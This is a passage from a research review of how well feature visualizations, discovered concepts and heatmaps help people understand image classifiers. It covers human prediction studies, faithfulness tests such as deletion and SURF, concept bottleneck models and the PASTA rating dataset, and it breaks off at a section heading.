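If a picture shows what causes a unit to respond, people should be able to predict how the response changes when that cause is removed. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this on the same network in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photo that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a square covering a different place. In one copy the square reduced the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought activated the unit more.

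Synthetic pictures should be especially useful here. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so it is hard to tell from photos alone which one a unit responds to. A synthetic picture could show the eyes without the face.

Fifty people took part in each of five conditions. Participants were right 67% of the time with synthetic pictures, and 66% to 67% of the time with photos, a mixture of photos and synthetic pictures, or photos blurred everywhere except at the most important place. With no reference pictures, they were still right 60% of the time.

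Most of the advantage over guessing therefore required no information about the unit. Two simple rules did about as well, each scoring 63%. One was to always choose the copy in which the main object was uncovered, and the other was to choose the copy whose square hid the less varied area. Lack of effort probably does not explain the low scores, because the two lead researchers also did the task and beat the other participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

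The units varied a good deal in difficulty. One of the easier ones seemed to respond to yellow and black, which participants could see in both the reference pictures and the test photo. The researchers could not tell from the pictures what one of the hardest units responded to. Participants also did better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit's activation.

Because the square has a fixed size, it may cover the eyes and half the face together, and then even someone who understood the unit might not know what to expect. This probably lowered the scores in every condition and could have hidden a small advantage for one kind of picture, but probably not a large one.

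### Larger and newer models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task with two different photos on nine models. The smallest was GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old and had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest was ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the models were trained like CLIP, on 400 million images with text. At least 63 people took part for each model, and about 30 of them judged each of its 84 randomly chosen units.

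There were good reasons to expect newer models to do better. A larger network has more units, so there is less need for one unit to represent several things. Models trained on more data also make decisions more like people's, which might mean they rely more on human concepts.

Neither mattered much. With photos as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. The small differences were mostly the opposite of what one would expect, with ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scoring below GoogLeNet. Units were no easier to predict in models that classified ImageNet more accurately or whose decisions more closely resembled people's.

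Synthetic pictures were less helpful than photos for every model the researchers tested them on. They left out the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make such pictures for them. A ResNet-50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input gave much better synthetic pictures than an ordinary ResNet-50, but photos were still far more useful.

The study tested single channels, which may put larger models at a disadvantage if their concepts lie along directions that combine many channels. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes one feature per unit. The same task would also work for the clusters and directions that concept discovery methods return, and it would be worth testing them this way.

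### Easy and difficult test images

In all these results, the test photos came from the extremes of a unit's activation, which makes the task easy. Suppose a unit responds strongly to dog faces, less strongly to cat faces and slightly to fur, and the choice is between a dog's face and an empty road. Someone who has concluded from the reference pictures that the unit detects dog faces will choose correctly, but so will someone who has concluded "animal", "fur" or "brown". To find out who is right, one would have to test them on a pair such as a cat's face and a dog's back.

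In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on two models, using less extreme test photos. For the first step up in difficulty, they kept the same reference pictures but drew the test photos from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Such a photo still activates the unit more than 99% of images do, but in a dataset of a million images, about 10,000 activate it more strongly.

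Even this small change sharply reduced accuracy when the references were photos. With synthetic pictures, accuracy was close to chance. Accuracy with photos fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that were easiest to predict in the original task were not reliably the easiest in the harder ones.

One objection is that a unit may respond to one thing when it is most active and to something else at lower strengths, so people could not have learned what they needed for the test from the reference pictures. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. That isn't conclusive, since the imaginary dog unit could have a smooth distribution too. But if the objection is right, it is a problem for the explanation as well as the test, because naming the unit after its top images describes only a small part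 of what it does. The same concern applies to most of the naming studies.

Borowski and colleagues used extreme images so that participants would do as well as possible, because they wanted to estimate an upper bound on how useful the pictures are. They warned that the results might not hold for less extreme images and planned to test this.

When scores are upper bounds, low ones are more informative than high ones. People could score 92% with quite a vague idea of what each unit does. The 67% in the occlusion task is more informative because the researchers had chosen the clearest cases there too.

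### Synthetic pictures that people find clearer

Feature visualization has improved since these experiments, which used a method from 2017. The main newer methods tested with people are MACO, which fixes the strength of each frequency in the image, and VITAL (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025).

VITAL takes real reference images, such as the 50 crops that most activate a unit, and records how the activations in several layers are distributed. It then adjusts a new image until that image's activations have a similar distribution, rather than trying to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Older methods tend to fill the picture with copies of the same pattern, which would produce far too many high activations to match the reference images. For units inside the network, VITAL also gives more weight to activations that contribute to the chosen unit. Otherwise, a picture for a beak detector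 might include grass because the reference photos do.

In the first of two user studies, 58 people rated how well pictures of classes fitted the class name, and how well pictures of inner units matched the crops that most activated them. They also described pictures of classes in their own words. VITAL scored highest on all three tasks. A program scored how similar each description was to the true class name, and VITAL's median was more than 0.2 above those of the other methods.

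The free descriptions are the most convincing of these results, because nothing on the screen suggested the answer. The comparison with crops gave VITAL an advantage, because it works by imitating the activations of such crops.

The second study was a choice task with 42 people, following a protocol also used in the MACO study. Participants were told at the start that the task was about predicting how changes such as occlusions affect parts of a network. For nine randomly chosen units inside a ResNet50, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the 2017 method. If everyone answered once about each unit, that is 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126. For four output units, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100%, and MACO reached 93%.

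The VITAL studies compared synthetic pictures only with one another. Görgün and colleagues included real photos in a separate test, which used CLIP instead of people to recognise the class shown. For ResNet50, CLIP recognised the class in 67% of VITAL's pictures, 69% of photos and 13% of MACO's pictures. This suggests that VITAL may have closed much of the gap with photos, but it is not evidence that people would predict a unit's behaviour at least as well from VITAL's pictures as from photos.

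The 95% in the VITAL test can't be compared with the 66% to 67% for photos in the earlier occlusion study. The 2017 method scored 67% in that study and 87% in the VITAL test, so the VITAL test was evidently much easier, perhaps because of the network or the units. A fair comparison would show one group VITAL's pictures and another group the crops used to make them. Anyone who can make the pictures already has the crops, so the pictures are only worth making if they add something to the crops.

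### Finding out what a classifier relies on

People usually want to understand a whole classifier, not one unit. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, asked whether explanations help people discover which features a classifier depends on. They object that participants in earlier studies of concept methods only assigned images to concepts, a task that can't measure what people learn about the model. The later matching task for HU-MCD has the same limitation.

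The researchers generated their own images of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, so that they would know the right answer. Each animal is made of eight blocks, and the two differ mainly in whether one pair of legs points inwards or outwards. In ambiguous cases, the animal's colour also helps, because Stretchies are more often red and Peekies more often blue. Block shape also tends to differ between the animals, except in ambiguous cases. Background colour and posture are unrelated to which animal is shown.

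The researchers then changed one feature at a time to measure what the trained classifier had learned. Changing the legs altered its answer in 42% of images, colour in 7%, block shape in 4% and background in 3%. The researchers counted legs, colour and shape as relevant. They excluded background because changing it had no consistent effect on the score, while changing shape pushed the score in a fairly consistent direction.

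Each participant saw one of three explanations. The baseline was a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns by how certain the classifier was. It contained no information about the classifier's internal workings.

The second explanation showed how an image would have to change to alter the classifier's score, which is called a counterfactual. The classifier was an invertible neural network, so every set of features z corresponds to exactly one image. If g turns an image into features and w holds the weights that produce the score, the altered image is

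g⁻¹(z + αw)

where α controls the size of the change. Unlike FeatInv, this needs no separate generator that might add its own details.

The third explanation was a set of automatically discovered concepts, based on ICE. The researchers factorized the activations of a middle layer into ten concepts and kept the five most closely related to the classifier's score. They showed each concept as a row of five images with the relevant regions highlighted.

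Participants marked each of five features as relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would give 50% correct answers on average. The analysis includes 192 of the 240 people who completed the study. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | All features | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid of examples | 81% | 86% | 59% | 93% | 96% | 70% |
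| Counterfactuals | 85% | 100% | 82% | 90% | 79% | 71% |
| Discovered concepts | 32% | 46% | 32% | 32% | 19% | 32% |

People did far worse with concepts than with plain examples, and even worse than chance, so the explanations misled them. Since there were only two possible answers, 81% must have called the background relevant when it wasn't, and about two thirds must have called the colour irrelevant when it mattered.

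The participants' comments help to explain why. Many expected a relevant feature to be fully highlighted every time. One complained that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted" when only the legs should have been. Another saw that the animal was highlighted and the background was not, and reasoned that this could be because of colour, shape or rotation. Because these properties occupy the same place, people can't tell from the highlighting which one matters.

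Sixt and colleagues gave the images overlapping properties to challenge existing methods, and they predicted that concepts would do worse than the baseline. But overlapping properties are normal in photos, as in the maps of the indigo bunting's breast. The concepts themselves may also have been poor. The best five correlated only 0.21 to 0.34 with the classifier's score, and the researchers had to drop ICE's ban on negative numbers because this network has negative activations. A different method might have found a cleaner concept for colour.

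The counterfactuals did not beat the baseline significantly overall, although they made the legs and the colour easier to identify. They also caused a new kind of mistake, because the background changed very slightly in the altered images and some participants concluded that it mattered. Regardless of condition, people often misjudged whether colour mattered because they expected a rule without exceptions. When they saw a blue Stretchy, they decided that colour could not be relevant.

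### Telling correct predictions from mistakes

People often want explanations so that they can notice when a model is wrong. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations help with this in 19 small studies with 950 participants in total. It did not test discovered concepts, but two of its four methods, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, are closely related to them. These classifiers compare parts of an image with prototypes, which are patches from training photos that the model treats as typical. The other two methods, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heatmaps.

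In one task, people saw a single prediction for a bird photo with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 66% to 76% of the correct predictions and 54% to 67% of the incorrect ones, depending on the explanation method. An explanation seems to make people believe a prediction largely regardless of whether it is right.

The main task made this harder to do. People saw explanations for four possible species, without their names, and chose the one they thought was correct. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

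| Method | Correct choices when the model was right | Correct choices when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71% | 26% |
| ProtoPNet | 55% | – |
| BagNet | 46% | 32% |
| ProtoTree | 34% | – |

When the model was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM's heatmaps did no better than guessing at identifying the correct species. This doesn't count entirely against the heatmaps, because an accurate explanation of a mistaken decision need not reveal the right answer. Asking people which species the model predicted is a fairer test. With Grad-CAM, they answered correctly 69% of the time when the model was right and 54% when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 50% and 30%, even though BagNet always predicts the class with the strongest heatmap, so people could in principle have seen the answer on the screen.

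ProtoTree scores how similar a patch in a photo is to a prototype, and participants rated the same matches. The correlation between the model's scores and the participants' ratings was only 0.06. Patches that the model treats as examples of the same part often don't look that way to people.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises *HIVE* for asking people to rate vague qualities on a fine scale, which they do unreliably. It also objects that the study hid the activation values and sorted prototypes by class, although many such models don't classify images that way. *HIVE* had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. ProtoPNet, for example, justifies one prediction with ten prototypes, each with its own heatmap, similarity score and weight. Simplifying may well have removed useful information, but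 showing everything would have tested whether participants could cope with that much detail.

### Learning to predict the classifier

In *HIVE*, people could see the explanation when they answered. Colin and colleagues' study of heatmaps instead tested people on new images without explanations. Participants first saw five images, each with the classifier's answer and an explanation, then predicted its answers for seven new ones. They did this three times, with new examples each time. An explanation that only revealed the classifier's answer for its own image would not help on this test, because people had to learn a rule that applied to other images.

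The usefulness of an explanation after K examples is

Utility-K = (accuracy of people trained with explanations) / (accuracy of people trained without them)

so a score above 1 means that the explanation helped. A further group saw heatmaps that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case people simply pay more attention when there is more to look at.

In the first of three scenarios, a classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier distinguished the leaves of two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third used two kinds of fox that a ResNet50 often confuses. In the first and third scenarios, the classifier got half of the images shown wrong, so participants could not succeed just by recognising the animal.

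In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues put concept explanations through the same test, and compared them with the earlier results for heatmaps. One version of CRAFT showed only the concepts for each class. The full version also marked where each concept appeared in each image. Averaged over the three rounds, people predicted the classifier correctly this often:

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
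|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the classifier | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Best of six heatmap methods | 82% | 85% | 60% |
| ACE | 71% | 79% | 47% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 85% | 85% | 53% |
| CRAFT, with locations | 94% | 86% | 52% |

The husky result is the best evidence in these studies that discovered concepts can help people understand a classifier. With CRAFT, people could predict nearly all of the classifier's answers, including its mistakes. This result contrasts with the 32% in the Peeky and Stretchy study. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that a background occupies a different part of the image from the animal, so a crop of snow is easier to interpret than a crop of a red, blocky leg, which could mean several things.

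For leaves, CRAFT was only about one point ahead of the best heatmap. ACE helped less than CRAFT in every scenario, so the benefit depends on the method, not just on whether it uses concepts.

No explanation helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues had suggested that heatmaps failed there because the highlighted parts of the two foxes look much alike, so knowing where those parts are doesn't help much. CRAFT was designed to show what matters in those parts, yet people who used it did no better than people without any explanation, and their average was lower. So a lack of that information can't be the whole problem. Fifteen examples may be too few to learn a subtle distinction, or the classifier may confuse the foxes for reasons that don't reduce to a rule people could learn.

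Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's concepts look coherent, with 36 machine learning experts and 37 other people. Participants had to find the one crop out of five that came from a different concept of the same class. Experts succeeded 70% of the time and the others 61%, where chance was 20%. For the narrower sub-concepts that CRAFT finds in earlier layers, success rates rose to 75% and 67%, though only the non-experts' increase was statistically significant. These scores are far below the 99% for ACE's concepts, but the two studies used different images and participants.

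In another test, people saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which group it fitted better. About three quarters of answers favoured the sub-concept. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a crop usually resembles a small group of similar crops more than a large, varied group, even when it belongs to both. A harder test would compare the sub-concept with an equally small group of crops chosen for their similar colours.

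Many researchers rank heatmap methods by faithfulness, which they measure by removing the pixels a method marks as most important and checking how far the classifier's score falls. Colin and colleagues compared these rankings with how much each method's heatmaps had helped people, and found, if anything, a weak negative relation. In the two scenarios where heatmaps helped, the least useful methods were among the most faithful. The comparison covers only six methods, and removing pixels produces odd images that may themselves affect the classifier. Still, a method that scores well on this test may do little to help people predict what the classifier will do.

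## Whether the model uses the concepts people can read

Researchers can test a heatmap's faithfulness to the model without a human judge by removing the pixels it marks as important. They test concepts in much the same way, and some also try to rebuild the model's predictions from the concepts alone. These two tests can produce quite different results for the same method.

### Removing and adding concepts

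LAD's tests changed the activations, but many deletion and insertion tests instead cover or uncover each concept's regions in the photo, starting with the concept ranked most important. If the ranking is right, the classifier's accuracy should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the top five ACE concepts, the network misclassified more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly. ACE's concepts evidently include regions that the network needs. But the strength of this evidence depends on how much of each photo those five concepts covered, because any network will fail once most of the object is greyed out.

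Vielhaben and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. They filled the gaps by extending the surrounding image into them, which looks more natural than grey. Accuracy fell faster with MCD's concepts than with ACE's. However, they warn that a single concept covering the whole object would give the steepest fall and be no more informative than a heatmap. PCA came close to this, with accuracy dropping after the first concept and then hardly changing.

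Grobrügge and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on 500 photos from ten ImageNet classes. HU-MCD beat ACE and MCD at deletion. At insertion it did as well as MCD or better, while ACE was close to guessing. They followed the original procedures for ACE and MCD, so part of the difference may come from how each method covers the removed regions. They also left out the segments that best matched the residual subspace, assuming these contain little of conceptual importance, so the tests can't show how much the network relies on them.

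Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that nobody knows how to remove a concept cleanly. A grey patch over a wheel removes the wheel but adds a grey patch, and setting a concept to zero inside the network may disturb other concepts. They also argue that the altered images or activations may be unlike anything the network encountered in training, so its response to them may reveal little about how it handles ordinary photos. They cite earlier work in which researchers hid a model's reliance on undesirable features by changing its behaviour on such inputs.

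Deletion can also miss concepts that matter. For example, LAD's score on a vision transformer was almost zero because the class token still held the information.

### Completeness and the residual

Completeness measures how much of the model's output the discovered concepts can recover on their own. MCD's exact sum does not measure this, because it includes a residual that covers whatever the concepts miss.

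Suppose a layer has two channels, with weights of 3 and 4 for the class "police van". The only discovered concept, "tyre", is the first channel, so the second is the residual.

| Photo | Activations | From "tyre" | From the residual | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0.5) | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| B | (1, 3) | 3 | 12 | 15 |

Both rows add up exactly, but "tyre" accounts for 86% of the score for photo A and only 20% for photo B, where most of the score comes from something without a name.

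To measure how much the concepts cover, Vielhaben and colleagues use the class's weight vector w and the part of it that lies in the residual:

η = 1 − ‖w_residual‖² / ‖w‖²

In the example, η is 1 − 16/25, or 0.36. This value describes the class as a whole, so it can differ a lot from the share in any one photo. The paper's police-van example uses enough concepts to bring η to 0.5, yet the residual slightly lowered the score for the photo shown. Two concepts that looked like windows and police markings contributed most of that score.

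On one version of ResNet50, MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts per class to reach an η of 0.5, while PCA needed 147. But each MCD concept contained about 44 directions, so MCD used roughly 210 directions, more than PCA's 147. This layer has 2,048 channels, so 210 random directions would cover only about a tenth of the squared weights. MCD's concepts therefore capture something important to the classifier. The reader sees about five sets of pictures instead of 147, but each set has to represent a space of about 44 dimensions.

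Coverage also depends on how the network was trained. For the class "beach wagon" (an estate car), five concepts reached an η of 0.89 in a ResNet50 trained with the original procedure and 0.49 in one trained with a newer procedure. Averaged over ten classes, three concepts covered more of the older network than 30 did of the newer one. The newer network was more accurate, at 84% against 80%, but higher accuracy does not always come with lower coverage, since a vision transformer with 86% accuracy reached an η of 0.84 with five concepts.

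### Rebuilding the prediction from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja call an explanation faithful if someone can use it to work out what the model will output. This requires a surrogate, a rule for turning the explanation into a prediction. They measure faithfulness by the average difference between the surrogate's output and the model's.

They fitted the tests from seven earlier papers into this framework and found that each paper had used a different one, without comparing it with the others. Five of the methods relied on deletion. The other two, ICE and ConceptSHAP, had surrogates, but Kumar and Ahuja find three faults in them:

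- Both surrogates rebuild the full activation vector and pass it through the rest of the network, and ConceptSHAP trains an extra network to do the rebuilding. A person looking at the concepts could not follow this calculation.
- Neither surrogate uses the importance scores, although these are part of what the user sees.
- Both check the result for only one class, so errors in the other classes go unnoticed.

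Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), simply multiplies the amount of each concept by its importance and adds the results. If pᵢₖ is the amount of class i's concept k in an image and αᵢₖ is its importance, the predicted score for class i is

ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ pᵢₖ

SURF has no parameters to train. It reports the average error in the class scores and an error in the probabilities. The probability error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the surrogate's, and runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If the model gives "police van" 90% and "taxi" 10%, and the surrogate gives them 60% and 40%, the probability error is 0.3, even though both rank the van first.

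Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on three explanations of known quality. The first was perfect, consisting of the classifier's own final weights. The second kept those directions but had random importance scores, and the third was entirely random. SURF gave them probability errors of 0, 0.862 and 0.883, respectively. ICE's surrogate gave a perfect result for the second explanation because it does not use importance scores. ConceptSHAP's surrogate matched the model's top class 9% of the time with the perfect explanation and 98% with the entirely random one.

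The 9% may reflect poor training, since the perfect directions contain everything the surrogate needs. The 98% is a more serious problem because it means a trained surrogate can recover the right answer from meaningless concepts. SURF has the same form as the layer it imitates, so it was bound to give the perfect explanation a perfect score.

The main benchmark used a ResNet-50 trained to recognise 101 classes of object. It used five concepts per class and included CDISCO, which finds directions by a technique related to PCA. The sparse autoencoder shared 505 latents across all classes, an average of five per class.

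| Method | Error in class scores | Error in probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Five of the seven methods usually identify the model's top class, but none reproduces its full output well. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none is faithful.

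High agreement on the top class did not carry over to other networks either. The supplement to *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2026) repeats the benchmark on two older networks. The sparse autoencoder matched the top class for 62% of images on VGG11 and 72% on InceptionV3, compared with 94% and 50% for ICE and 51% and 8% for CRAFT.

Part of the error comes from the test's use of importance scores as multipliers in a sum that predicts the class scores. ICE's importance scores are TCAV scores, which ignore the size of a concept's effect, so the sum gets the size of the class scores wrong. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja could take the right multipliers from the classifier's own weights. Still, if a reader can't combine the importance scores into a prediction, it is fair to ask what those scores explain.

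The test also applies every class's concepts to every photo, so it uses the concepts for "chair" on a photo of a cat. Most of these methods find a class's concepts using only photos of that class, and Kumar and Ahuja think this mismatch is one reason for the large errors. A classifier picks the class with the highest score, so a full explanation has to account for why "chair" scored lower as well as why "cat" scored high. Someone who only wants to know which features made the photo look like a cat may not care about the chair score.

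According to the supplement, the researchers set the residual to zero for MCD and HU-MCD because users can't interpret it. With the residual included, both methods would have reproduced every class score exactly, so their errors measure how much of the model's output came from the residual.

### Building the concepts into the model

Another approach is to make the model use the concepts. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) places a sparse autoencoder inside an image classifier and passes only the rebuilt activations to the next layer, so later layers never receive what the autoencoder fails to capture.

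The rest of the classifier consists of B-cos layers. Each one multiplies its input by weights that depend on that input. For any given image, the layers after the autoencoder therefore combine into a single weighted sum, and each class score splits exactly into contributions:

score for class c = Σₖ contribution of concept k to class c

The same property lets the researchers trace each concept back to individual pixels. In one photo of a school bus, a concept for the colour yellow contributed 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

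In a FaCT model, all classes share the same concepts, which helps to explain mistakes. When one such model classified a basketball photo as volleyball, concepts for balls, jerseys and limbs contributed to both classes. CRAFT found separate concepts for each class, including what looked like a floor in both, and gave no indication that they were related.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues introduced the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different photos. For each photo, they average DINOv2's vectors over the region that activates the concept. They then measure how similar these averages are across pairs of photos and subtract the result for a concept with random regions. Without the subtraction, methods that find concepts within one class would have an unfair advantage, because random regions score about 0.40 in photos of a single class and almost zero across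 the whole dataset.

FaCT's concepts in a ResNet-50 had a C²-score of 0.37, compared with 0.09 for single channels in the same kind of network. FaCT also scored higher than CRAFT. The score relies on DINOv2 to measure similarity, but it agreed reasonably well with people. For 33 of 38 participants, its correlation with their ratings of late-layer concepts was above 0.4.

Those ratings come from a study in which volunteers scored the interpretability of 200 FaCT concepts and 60 single channels from 1 to 5. They scored the FaCT concepts much higher. The study did not include CRAFT or an autoencoder trained on an ordinary network, so it doesn't show that building concepts into the model makes them more readable than extracting them afterwards.

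Adding the autoencoder lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3 percentage points compared with the same B-cos network without one. That figure doesn't include any accuracy lost by using B-cos layers.

Accuracy also fell faster in deletion tests when concepts were removed in order of FaCT's exact contributions than when they were ranked by the importance estimates used in earlier methods. In an early layer, removing only a few concepts made accuracy collapse. These concepts were active on every image, and the researchers suspect that they represent average features needed to rebuild any activation. Keeping these concepts in place prevented the collapse, and FaCT's contributions still gave the best ranking.

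The "always-on" concepts make the model's reasoning harder to interpret. They are very important to every prediction, but because they are active on every image, it is hard to describe them by what their images have in common.

### When random concepts work

A model can also make accurate predictions from concepts that mean nothing. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers that turn an existing network's activations into scores for named concepts, such as "yellow belly", and then use those scores to choose a class. Developers usually judge these models by their accuracy.

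The researchers replaced the named concepts with random directions and trained only the final classifier. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photos in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions. Models with named concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions.

Random directions preserve the information in the activations, as did Bau and colleagues' rotation of AlexNet's units, and the final classifier can learn to recover it. If the activations occupy only a few dimensions of a large space, even a fairly small number of random directions can be enough.

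Schmalwasser and colleagues ran a more direct test using drawings of single objects from 36 classes, such as a red striped square. They trained models with concept labels from several sources and measured how often the concept scores were right. They then compared the trained final classifier with the true rule, under which a red striped square has to be red, striped and square.

| Source of the concept labels | Concept scores correct | Accuracy, trained classifier | Accuracy, true rule |
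|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Correct labels on very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Grounding DINO, an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The trained classifier is almost perfect in every row, even where the concept scores are badly wrong. Grounding DINO's 85% looks good only because most concepts are probably absent from any one drawing, so a model that rarely detects anything will often be right.

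Random labelling errors did little harm because they tend to cancel out in training. Consistent errors don't cancel out, so if a labelling program labels a boat in every image that contains water, the model will learn a "boat" concept that responds to water.

The drawings are very different from the images CLIP and Grounding DINO usually process, so the models' errors may be smaller on photos. But the general result also applies to discovered concepts. If a trained network can recover predictions from a set of concepts, the concepts contain the necessary information, even if their names are wrong. For example, FaCT's high accuracy is not evidence that people can read its concepts.

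### Is there a trade-off?

*Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja, 2025) presents the argument that readability trades off against faithfulness, because a readable explanation loses information when it replaces a complicated calculation with a simpler one. The model itself would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but nobody could read it.

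They also point out that existing methods look for what the photos of a class have in common, while a classifier needs whatever separates that class from the others, which may be different. All dogs have fur, for example, but so do cats, so "fur" does little to tell them apart. When the researchers instead chose concepts to make the explanation as faithful as possible, the error was at least 30% lower than with the best earlier method they tested.

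Vielhaben and colleagues think that networks probably don't rely entirely on human-like features. They left out any step that would favour readable concepts, because such a step could make a network look more understandable than it is.

However, Grobrügge and colleagues report that HU-MCD's concepts are easier to understand and more faithful than those of ACE and MCD. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues make a similar claim for FaCT.

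Although Kumar and Ahuja reject the deletion test behind the claim for HU-MCD, their results partly support the claim. With five concepts per class, HU-MCD had a slightly lower probability error than MCD, and people had also found its concepts easier to match. But as the number of concepts grew, MCD became more faithful than HU-MCD. This may be because SAM's outlines limit what HU-MCD can find, however many concepts it returns.

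That result fits a trade-off, since MCD's advantage appears only with longer explanations, which people struggle with. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, participants already recognised a smaller share of the concepts when the list grew from 8 to 16.

FaCT is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it first appears. Its concepts are more readable than single channels, but single channels are often hard to interpret. Its faithfulness comes from changing the model, which somewhat reduces accuracy. The resulting models have 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, and a reader who looks at only the six largest contributions to a prediction again misses part of the calculation. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues acknowledge that some of their concepts are uninterpretable and that a model without them might not perform as well.

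So a method can become more readable without becoming less faithful. ConceptSHAP and CDISCO reproduce the model's output so poorly that a better method could easily improve on both their readability and their faithfulness. The best methods may still face a trade-off between the two, but the evidence for one is mostly indirect, because studies tend to measure readability and faithfulness on different models or with different sets of concepts.

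A better test would compare each concept's contribution with people's ratings of it, within the same model. FaCT already provides exact contributions, along with people's ratings of 200 concepts. If the concepts with the largest contributions tended to get the lowest ratings, that would be much stronger evidence of a trade-off than a comparison between methods.

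## What ratings of explanation quality measure

The simplest way to evaluate an explanation is to show it to people and ask how good it is. Ratings are easy to collect, and they cover things that no calculation on the network can measure, such as whether a picture is confusing. But people who call an explanation trustworthy usually see only the explanation, not what the network computes, so they can judge how clear it is but have to guess whether it is faithful to the network.

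### The PASTA ratings

In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) collected 633,000 ratings of explanations in a dataset called PASTA, which they describe as the largest of its kind. They used 20 methods to explain the answers that seven kinds of classifier gave for 1,000 photos from four datasets. Fourteen of the methods produce heatmaps. The other six explain concept bottleneck models, whose concepts, such as "beak" and "headlight", are named in advance. The ratings therefore don't cover discovered concepts.

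The 24 annotators were based in India and aged 19 to 37. They were trained in deep learning and explanation methods, and met the researchers weekly to clear up confusion. They rated each explanation on a five-point scale for whether it matched how they would explain the class themselves, whether it could be trusted, whether it was easy to understand, and whether people of any background could understand it. They also answered two questions about how much the explanation changed when the researchers altered the photo slightly or strongly.

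Five people rated each of about 21,100 explanations. Kazmierczak and colleagues report that each annotator rated 147 explanations, but the totals imply about 4,400. Anyone who rates that many is likely to develop habits, such as giving every tidy heatmap a score of four.

Heatmaps got better ratings than concept explanations on five of the six questions. The researchers suggest this may be because heatmaps take less effort to read. However, the two formats explained different classifiers, so some of the difference in ratings may come from the models. For example, if a concept bottleneck model wrongly detects a wheel in a photo of a cat, an accurate explanation will mention the wheel and look absurd.

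The table shows the average ratings for the first four questions and two measures of agreement. An agreement of 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and large disagreements lower the score more than small ones. The last column is for a program that predicts the ratings.

| Question | Average rating | One annotator and the most common rating | Program and the most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches my own explanation | 2.83 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
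| Can be trusted | 2.82 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Easy to understand | 3.46 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Understandable to most people | 3.44 | 0.75 | 0.22 |

The annotators' agreement looks high partly because each annotator is compared with the group's most common rating, which includes their own. If five annotators each picked a rating from one to five at random, each would match the most common rating about 46% of the time, but another annotator's rating only 20% of the time. The measure corrects for some chance agreement, but not for this overlap. Comparing each annotator with the other four would avoid it.

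People rated the explanations higher for clarity than for trustworthiness. Kazmierczak and colleagues take this as a sign that current methods are better at displaying explanations than at conveying what the model does. But the annotators had no way to check what the model did. The researchers measured the heatmaps' faithfulness separately, by altering pixels in four ways and recording how much the classifier's confidence changed. The correlation between these results and the trust ratings was only 0.03 to 0.11. Tests that alter pixels have their own problems, but we would expect a stronger correlation if trust ratings contained much information about faithfulness.

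### When a program becomes the judge

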